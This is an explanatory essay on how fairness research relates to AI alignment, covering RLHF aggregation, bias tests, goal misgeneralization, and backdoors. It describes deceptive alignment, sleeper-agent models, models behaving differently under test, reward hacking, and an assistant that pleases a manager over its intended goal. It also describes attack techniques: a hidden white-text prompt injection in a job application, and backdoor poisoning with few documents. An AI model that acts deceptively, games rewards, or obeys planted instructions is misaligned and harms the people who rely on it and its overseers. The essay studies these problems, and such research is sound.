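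Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't reoffend. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every case perfectly, and they can come close only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges' estimates.

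The choice of criterion matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score added a year to a sentence, then by Chouldechova's method and the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) went further and called for a change of method, in which reformers would also ask why the base rates differ and whether so much should depend on a prediction.

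### One reward for many people

As early as 2018, the alignment researchers Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield wrote in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that fairness and bias in machine learning are "fundamentally alignment problems", since they arise from the difficulty of representing human values. They said the same about combining the preferences of everyone an artificial agent affects.

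The three criteria do not transfer easily to chatbots. A request for advice usually has no later outcome, such as repayment or rearrest, to serve as Y, and the company may not know which groups a user belongs to. But RLHF raises a related problem because it typically fits a single reward model to the judgments of people who disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from two early projects and shows that RLHF can turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

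Suppose a user asks a chatbot to suggest a drink, and 70 percent of raters prefer "coffee" to "tea". RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers coffee depends on the two rewards:

Pr(coffee preferred) = e^r(coffee) / (e^r(coffee) + e^r(tea))

This equals 70 percent when the reward for coffee exceeds the reward for tea by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. So far, the reward model represents the disagreement accurately.

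The second stage trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to:

(starting probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.1 and a starting model that suggests each drink equally often, the chatbot becomes about 4,800 times as likely to suggest coffee as tea. The 30 percent of raters who preferred tea have almost no influence on the result. Without any penalty, the chatbot would always suggest coffee, even if only 51 percent of raters preferred it.

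With β = 1, the same chatbot would end up suggesting coffee 70 percent of the time if it began by suggesting coffee and tea equally often, but only about 21 percent of the time if it began by suggesting tea nine times out of ten. Xiao and colleagues therefore attributed the distortion to the training objective itself, since it occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

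They replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes 70 to 30 the best solution from any starting point. A version of this method, tested on two small language models, reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent. Whether a chatbot should match preferences like this depends on the question. If 70 percent of raters picked the right answer to an arithmetic problem, the chatbot still shouldn't give the wrong answer 30 percent of the time.

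### What the comparisons leave out

Researchers often call work on this problem "pluralistic alignment". It aims to build models that serve people with different values. Much of its mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. That theory is far older than machine learning, so its use in alignment does not by itself show that fairness research influenced alignment research.

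*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward fitting as a voting rule that few people chose deliberately. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, it ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

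The reward is also sensitive to paraphrases. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A gets the higher reward. Then the chatbot produces a clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A still beats a randomly chosen alternative 51 percent of the time. But B beats A 49 percent of the time and the paraphrase every time, an average of 74.5 percent, so B now gets the higher reward even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

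Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as fitted to a "mythical user" and studies how badly real users might do as a result. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest, while any other answer is worth nothing to the first group and 0.1 to the rest. Under one plausible level of noise in people's choices, the first group picks that one answer 99 percent of the time and everyone else picks it 38 percent of the time. Overall, it wins about half its comparisons, as the other answers do, although its average value to users is about 2.5 times as high.

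If each user provides only one comparison, no training method can avoid losses of this size in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues measured the loss by "distortion", the best achievable average value divided by the average value users get. Distortion depends on b, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more (b = 5 in the example). When b is large, the lowest possible worst-case distortion is about b/2. Nash learning achieves this by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons.

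RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about b, and can grow exponentially with b if the chatbot must stay close to its starting model. But according to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Kazusato Oko and colleagues later found that capping extreme rewards keeps distortion roughly proportional to b, provided that both answers in each comparison come independently from the starting model.

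A good average may hide a group that does badly. In a 2026 paper, Brodkey and colleagues addressed this problem with methods from fairness research. In 2018, Aaron Roth and others studied how a classifier can look fair to broad groups, such as men and women, while treating some smaller subgroup badly. The 2026 paper cites this work and adapts a later algorithm for overlapping groups, which Roth also helped develop. The Simons Collaboration on Algorithmic Fairness was one of the paper's funders. In this case, fairness research influenced alignment through its people and methods as well as its vocabulary.

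The main difficulty is that groups overlap. Someone may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, but can receive only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one set of preferences per group, blends the sets for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

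They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28 percent more value. The new algorithm reduced this to 1.08. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so learning from the whole population was worse for the worst-served group than choosing at random. In a second test, with a language model simulating people of different ages and backgrounds, the new algorithm scored 1.07, ordinary Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74.

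These tests are small, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data. The method also requires a company to know details such as users' age and gender, and to give them different answers based on those details. That may be harmless in answers about coffee, but in career advice it could be the kind of bias that bias tests are meant to detect.

### Who gets asked?

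*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that RLHF shifted models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people and away from those of older and religious people. Collecting more data from the same sort of raters would not correct this, because it would still leave out people who were never asked. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to familiar errors in opinion surveys, such as the one that arises when people who decline to take part differ from those who agree.

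Rodemann and colleagues would rather align systems with explicit principles than with observed preferences. But people disagree about principles too, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so someone still has to combine their views. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on standard benchmarks in areas such as mathematics. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offered no formal guarantees and did not use established results from social choice.

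Other researchers try to preserve disagreement instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of reward models so that if 70 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, about 70 percent of the models score it higher. Nobody has to define groups of raters in advance, and a fairly small set of models is enough. Raters may also exaggerate their preferences to get their way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that give them no reason to exaggerate, such as picking one person at random and following that person's preferences.

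All of these methods count whatever preferences people have, including cruel or bigoted ones. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the case against a single average but argues for a minimum standard that no vote can override, and acknowledges that this would exclude a vast range of actual preferences. As with COMPAS, the mathematics can show the trade-offs of each choice but not who should make it.

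### Harmlessness, bias tests and system cards

Fairness had a more direct effect on what companies train chatbots to do. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and said that a harmless assistant should not be discriminatory. Raters soon began comparing answers by these standards. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that this approach falls far short of making AI safe or ethical.

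Harmlessness training adopted fairness research's aim of preventing discrimination but not its method of measuring it. A rater who reads a single letter of recommendation written by a chatbot can reject it if it is openly sexist, but can't tell whether the chatbot writes slightly weaker letters for women. Detecting that requires comparing many letters, as ProPublica compared many risk scores.

Bias benchmarks supply some of that measurement. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) in 2021. In one example, the model reads about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride and has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The first version doesn't include the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. A second version adds the missing fact, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when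 it lacks evidence and whether it still does so when it has some, but not whether a chatbot is equally useful to young and old people.

In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used BBQ in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* to test whether models trained with RLHF would become less biased if simply told to avoid bias. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could do this, and the effect generally grew with model size and further RLHF. In another test, a model decided whether to admit a student to a law course, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With suitable instructions, large models could treat students equally regardless of race, and some overcorrected and favored Black students.

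In this experiment, alignment training gave the model the ability to follow an instruction, and fairness research supplied the tests of whether following it made any difference. Whoever writes the instruction must still make the hard choice between ignoring race and equalizing outcomes, because "do not discriminate" can mean either.

The reports in which companies publish such results also draw on fairness research. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed "model cards" at the conference now called FAccT. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, including groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women. In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI named model cards and an earlier kind of system card from Meta as inspirations.

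Differences between groups had been central to model cards, but bias was one risk among many in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4 and o1 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4. The GPT-4 card also discussed weapons, hacking and whether the model could copy itself. The o1 card, from 2024, and the Claude Opus 4 card, from 2025, both included results from BBQ. The Claude card also reported tests for political bias and had a long section on whether the model might deceive or resist its developers.

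### What stayed behind

By 2019 many fairness researchers doubted that a model could be fair by itself. In "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argued that fairness is a property of the whole system of people, institutions and technology. A risk score that passes every test may still do harm if judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others. Alignment researchers knew of this argument. "The Challenge of Value Alignment" (2021) and "AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient" (2026) both cite it alongside technical work on alignment.

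Alignment research cited the argument without adopting its subject matter. Someone whom COMPAS wrongly flags needs a way to challenge the score and a court that can change the decision. RLHF has no equivalent. Raters, who are usually paid, choose between answers generated by a company's model, and they need not be among the people those answers affect. Even in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the public proposed principles but the company decided what to do with them.

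There are reasonable arguments for leaving these subjects to others. A society can't apply its choice of values to a system that nobody can steer, so it makes sense for some people to work only on steering. Alignment researchers also had no special knowledge of courts or welfare offices. Some failures, such as a system resisting shutdown, would be bad for almost everyone. "Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment" accepts that people may share values about safety, but rejects that assumption for questions on which cultures and beliefs differ.

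The main objection is that steering and choosing values are hard to separate in practice. A developer who sets a penalty weight of 0.1 has also decided how much the minority will count, perhaps without noticing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* adds that testing a model alone can miss problems that arise from how people use it, how assistants affect one another and how institutions respond. It proposes a "sociotechnical" form of alignment that weighs the claims of users, developers and society. This brings back much of what Selbst and colleagues wanted, but someone still needs the authority to weigh those claims.

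The COMPAS dispute also depended on public access to records, which is mostly missing for chatbots. Florida's open-records laws let reporters obtain thousands of decisions and match them with what happened afterwards. Outsiders can send a chatbot as many test questions as they like, but they usually can't see the raters' judgments, the reward model or the conversations in which the chatbot may have treated people unequally.

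## Do the two programs guard against the same failures?

The two programs guard against some of the same failures. Both study attacks on models and conditions that differ from those in training. Fairness and AI ethics researchers also study the harm institutions do with models that work as intended, which alignment researchers mostly don't study. Alignment researchers also worry about a model that skillfully pursues an aim nobody wanted. Earlier research on distribution shift and backdoors gave them ways to study this failure in experiments.

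### One bad decision, five causes

A threat model describes who or what may cause a failure, what they can do and what counts as a failure. It also helps to ask who is harmed and what evidence would show that a safeguard works. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to screen applications for nursing jobs, and the assistant rejects an excellent nurse. At least five things may have gone wrong.

The nurse may have lost the place to a rival who hid a line of white text in their own application, telling the assistant to rank it first. This attacker controls only one input but can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

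Or the applicants may have changed. The assistant learned from the files of nurses who trained locally, but this nurse trained abroad, and the assistant doesn't recognize the certificates. Nobody is looking for the assistant's weak points, so the damage depends on how common such applications are.

Perhaps the assistant did exactly what the hospital wanted. The hospital rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and this nurse took two years off work to care for a parent. The nurse has nobody to appeal to, and a more accurate assistant would only apply the rule more consistently.

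The hospital may also have set the wrong objective. It wanted good nurses but rewarded the assistant for picking people who stay a long time. Applicants with few other options stay longest, and this nurse had many options.

Finally, the hospital may set the right objective and still get an assistant that pursues a different one. Suppose the hospital rewarded the assistant for picking nurses who later did well on the wards, and the personnel manager also liked all of those nurses. An assistant that learned to please the manager would have scored as well as one that learned to find good nurses. Then a manager who dislikes unusual careers takes over. The assistant writes persuasive summaries of the candidates this manager will like and leaves the nurse out.

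| Cause | What it can do | Who suffers | Evidence that a safeguard works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Choose inputs or tamper with training data | The employer and honest applicants | Skilled attackers fail even when they know the defense |
| Changed environment | Alter the mix of applications, without aiming at weak points | Applicants unlike those in the training data | Accuracy holds on new applications, or the assistant flags those it can't judge |
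| Unjust institution | Decide how to use the system and who may appeal | People whom its rules exclude | Those people get better outcomes, and appeals can succeed |
| Badly specified objective | Push all of training toward the wrong result | The employer and applicants | People who look beyond the score find the results good |
| Model's own unwanted aim | Use the model's full skill in pursuit of the aim | Anyone the aim affects | The model behaves well where the unwanted aim and the intended one conflict |

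The last two causes are easy to confuse. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by how well the model scores on its training objective. A model trained on the wrong objective does something unintended but still scores highly, while a model that has picked up an unwanted aim scores poorly once conditions change. In the example, the hospital would see excellent figures for staff turnover in the first case and worsening work on the wards in the second.

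The 2016 safety agenda had no clear place for unwanted aims. Amodei and colleagues considered systems that fail despite a correct objective, but they had in mind systems with false beliefs caused by poor data or an overly simple model. An assistant that knows which nurses are good but works to please the manager doesn't fit that description. According to Langosco and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were discussing related concerns outside academic journals that year.

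Harm by institutions is the hardest of the five to find by testing a model. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods may explain the racial gap in COMPAS risk scores. If so, arrest records partly measure where the police patrol. The equalized odds criterion compares error rates calculated by treating those records as the truth, so a score could satisfy it and still pass on the effects of the policing.

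### From shifted data to misplaced goals

Machine learning researchers had studied changed environments for years before alignment researchers took an interest. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. If x is an application, y is whether the applicant would make a good nurse, p₀ describes the training data and p* describes the data in use, then:

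p₀(x) ≠ p*(x), but p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

Amodei and colleagues described the standard remedy of weighting each training example by p*(x) / p₀(x). Suppose 90 percent of the training applications came from new graduates and 10 percent from experienced nurses, but the hospital now gets equal numbers of each. The assistant is right about 95 percent of the graduates and 70 percent of the experienced nurses. With the weights, each graduate's file counts 0.56 times (50/90) and each experienced nurse's file counts 5 times (50/10), so the expected accuracy falls from 92.5 to 82.5 percent.

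The remedy needs enough examples of the rarer kind. If only one training file in 1,000 came from an experienced nurse, each of those files would count 500 times, and the estimate would depend on a few people. Amodei and colleagues were more troubled by the assumption that p(y | x) stays the same. Nobody can test that assumption without correct answers from the new setting, which developers usually lack, so a system may fail without anyone noticing.

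Reweighting does not fix a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In MIRI's example of tanks photographed only on cloudy days, there is no picture of a tank in sunshine to weight more heavily. "Tank" and "cloudy" fit the training data equally well, and a network tends to learn whichever is easier.

Langosco and colleagues built the same ambiguity into video games played by reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. In CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was put in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in new conditions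 but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward.

An imperfect correlation can have the same effect. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

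The mechanism is a spurious correlation, and Langosco and colleagues present their finding as a kind of failure under distribution shift. They cite the early papers on adversarial examples and the literature on shortcuts in image classifiers. They add a distinction between losing a skill and using it to pursue the wrong goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

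The distinction also affects which remedies make sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is worth achieving. A better model of the world normally makes the agent more reliable, but if its model of what is worth achieving is biased, it also becomes better at pursuing the wrong goals. For example, upgrading the hospital's manager-pleasing assistant would make its summaries more persuasive while it still favored the wrong nurses.

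Varying the training data, a familiar remedy, worked in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent go for it far more often. The levels' layouts already varied widely, but that had not helped, so the researchers had to know that the coin's position was the feature to vary.

One can reasonably doubt whether such an agent has a "goal" at all. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent seeks the wall at the end of the level or simply moves right. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials. Yet the critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, rated positions next to the wall most highly. A gradient map, a tool from explainability research, also highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin when applied to the critic. The "goal" is therefore a good summary of what the agent did, but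 the agent's parts had learned different things.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing some goal or following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, the comparison assigned a 99.99 percent probability of goal pursuit to an agent that headed for the wrong square and 7 percent to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

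*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and required that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. This excludes an agent that runs past the coin only because it can't recognize one in an unfamiliar place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a related check by measuring how well failing agents pursue the suspected wrong goal. In its version of the key game, at most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

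More recent experiments test which goals agents carry into new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch objects such as a red cross from mazes, most in two stages with a different target in each. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects and used the choices to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of pairs held back for testing, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even where training had not shaped them directly. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

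That persistence is worth studying because companies also train chatbots in stages, but these experiments used tiny agents in simple mazes. Their results also differ on which features agents learn to follow. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by color, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

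Similar cases occur in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The labels were right, but the model learned to favor position A instead of the correct answer.

### Is an unwanted aim a kind of instability?

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte et al., 2026), a paper from trustworthy machine learning, proposes a way to compare all these demands. It describes fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability as requirements that a model stay stable when something changes.

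Fairness concerns changes to a person's group. If someone asks a chatbot for a letter of recommendation and replaces "he" with "she", the letter should stay equivalent. Robustness concerns changes of environment, such as a different hospital. Privacy requires that adding or removing one person's training data hardly affects the model. Explainability requires the model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones in a predictable and meaningful way.

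This scheme helps explain why the demands conflict. Binkyte and colleagues simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A patient's age affected the prediction through lab results, which the researchers treated as a legitimate route, and through type of insurance, which they treated as an unfair stand-in for age. A fairness method that couldn't distinguish these two routes weakened both and made the predictions less accurate. Adding random noise to all the data also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from other facts.

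In tests on one artificial dataset, a model that used a map of causes and effects did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge did better on data from a hospital that the models had not seen. The first result is partly due to the test design, because the same map determined which influences counted as fair.

Unwanted aims fit the scheme only in part. The CoinRun agent's behavior was extremely stable, since it ran right wherever the coin was, but its success at getting the coin changed. Requiring stability catches this failure only if someone can state the intended goal and measure success in the new setting. That is easy for coins but hard for a hospital assistant, because it may take years to tell whether its hires were good. Testing the chatbot's letters, by contrast, only requires comparing two texts.

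Testers must also choose which changes to test. A hospital can hold back one department's data to check a model's robustness, but an unwanted aim shows only under a change that separates it from the intended aim, and perhaps nobody knows which change would do that. Binkyte and colleagues warn that if all training environments share the same hidden pattern, a model may settle on "spurious but stable correlations". CoinRun's training levels are an example, because they had many layouts but the coin was always in the same position.

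*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive evidence that leading language models can tell artificial tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in the two, stable results, even across many tests, are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. The scheme can include a requirement that a model keep the intended aim, but it does not provide evidence that the model does so.

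### Backdoors, planted by others

Security researchers had already studied models that pass every test and misbehave later. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier or downloads a finished one. The supplier can do anything during training, but the customer will reject a model that does badly on a private set of test pictures. A malicious supplier therefore needs a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

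Gu and colleagues trained a road sign classifier partly on stop signs that had a small sticker and were labeled "speed limit". When the sticker was a yellow square, the network classified 90 percent of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network trained without the altered signs. The customer's test pictures contain no stickers, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

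The backdoor partly survived retraining. After Gu and colleagues adapted the network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 percent on ordinary signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. In a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

Unlike the accidental flaws that adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is planted deliberately. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are meant to treat inputs with certain features differently. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a single trigger can work on any input and in any model poisoned with it. The basic threat model has changed little. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still assumes an adversary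 who distributes a model that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears.

With language models, the attacker doesn't have to be the supplier, because developers train them on public web pages that outsiders can edit. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that share could be 260 million tokens, so large models seemed harder to poison.

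Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and included Nicholas Carlini. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text.

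Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger could undo the refusals, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that 250 web pages can sabotage a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to plant, and more complicated ones may need more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

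### Backdoors, planted as a stand-in

Alignment researchers also used backdoors to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only because it detects that it is in training, and then acts differently later. Nobody knew how to find a clear natural case, so Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Daniel Ziegler of the injury classifier project, planted an artificial one in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though the team had not planted them during the initial training.

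*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one, and a sign that training is over to the trigger. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the deceptive model, so ARC treats the training process itself as the adversary. In a talk on the same work, also with that title, Hilton (2024) gave a reason close to Christiano's in 2018: RLHF improves a model's average behavior but gives no good guarantee about the worst case.

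ARC's researchers turned the comparison into a mathematical game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker picks a function, which represents a well-behaved model. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker makes an altered function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

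A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d measures the functions' complexity (for a neural network, roughly the number of parameters). The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. Small samples will usually miss the altered inputs, so the vote shows how the original would have answered, and a disagreement between the vote and the suspect model exposes the trigger. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can hide a backdoor almost perfectly from a defender with limited computing power.

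ARC doubts that the winning defense would work against real deception. The defense relies on the trigger being chosen at random, while a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. New models trained to replace the suspect might also become deceptive for the same reasons. However, unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process.

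Experiments with planted behavior have a similar limitation. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as either of two characters, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were identical except for their labels.

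Training had only selected Alice, so the model still had the ability to answer. Barzdukas and colleagues call such models existence proofs. They show that a model can succeed in training and still fail elsewhere, but the people who make them don't expect them to closely resemble natural failures.

Some evidence also supports the suspicion that planted behavior is easier to find than natural flaws. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have some odd property, such as a false belief about baking cakes. It compared each model's internal numbers with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training. An AI investigator that could see them was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only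 chat with the models.

These traces seem to come from training on many examples about one subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, though it sometimes weakened the planted behavior too. A detection tool that works on such a model may therefore be detecting a side effect of the planting, and an aim that arose during ordinary training might not have that side effect.

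A tool's failures are therefore more informative than its successes. If it can't find a behavior that left such traces, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. Tests of whether safety training removes a backdoor are harder to interpret, because researchers choose how firmly to plant the backdoor, and an aim that a model developed without anyone intending it could be more or less persistent than the backdoor.

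Some experiments come closer to the unplanned case. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training a language model on one narrow kind of material, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave broadly, even though no one trains for the broad misbehavior directly. Six of the 33 models with readable traces were of this kind. They still share some of the artificiality of models with planted aims, because researchers choose the narrow behavior.

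## Who paid for the research, and why?

Funders paid for similar research for different reasons. The US military wanted AI that an enemy could not fool. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds academic science, and Amazon jointly funded fairness research intended to help people accept AI. Charities that worried about disasters from advanced AI sometimes paid the same kinds of researchers but called the work AI safety. Some evidence suggests that this money produced research that would not otherwise have happened, but there is much less evidence that it persuaded established researchers to change subjects.

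### The 2015 grants

Elon Musk promised $10 million for research in early 2015, after seeing how many AI researchers had signed the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. That summer the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total for this first round at $6.5 million. Of this, $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving.

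The grants funded both trustworthy machine learning and AI alignment research. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to build simple models of alignment problems, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received money to make AI systems explain their decisions. Stefano Ermon proposed reasoning methods with worst-case guarantees. Thomas Dietterich wanted AI systems to act cautiously in situations their designers had not anticipated.

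Another grant helped pay for Paul Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christiano had proposed systems that act as a human operator would have acted, without asking the operator each time. He expected two difficulties: a system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might be unable to judge work too complex to understand unaided. The second difficulty is close to what the 2016 paper called scalable oversight.

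Two of Christiano's co-authors on that paper were also involved in the grants. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer program on rationality, and the grants supported his workshop at a large machine learning conference in 2016. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the panel that reviewed proposals. In a review a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, which its staff thought would not have happened without his support, and four of the ten received money.

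Open Philanthropy had mainly hoped to help the field grow. Its reviewers thought the grants had led researchers in neighboring fields to consider working on safety and had made the subject more respectable. But they had become more worried about proposals that were only nominally about safety, from researchers who would continue their existing work. Many of the grants were small. Some three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

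### What the public programs were for

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planned its explainable AI program in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. The agency wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that future "warfighters" would need explanations to understand, appropriately trust and manage their machine partners. Open Philanthropy's reviewers suspected that interest in the 2015 grants had contributed to the program, but they had no specific evidence, and the military purpose is enough to explain why DARPA funded it.

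The evidence of influence on NSF was better. Partly because of the open letter, an NSF program director contacted Stuart Russell, a co-author of the research priorities behind it. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals should include language similar to the institute's own call. This shows that safety advocates could influence what a government agency asked for, but not that researchers changed their work as a result.

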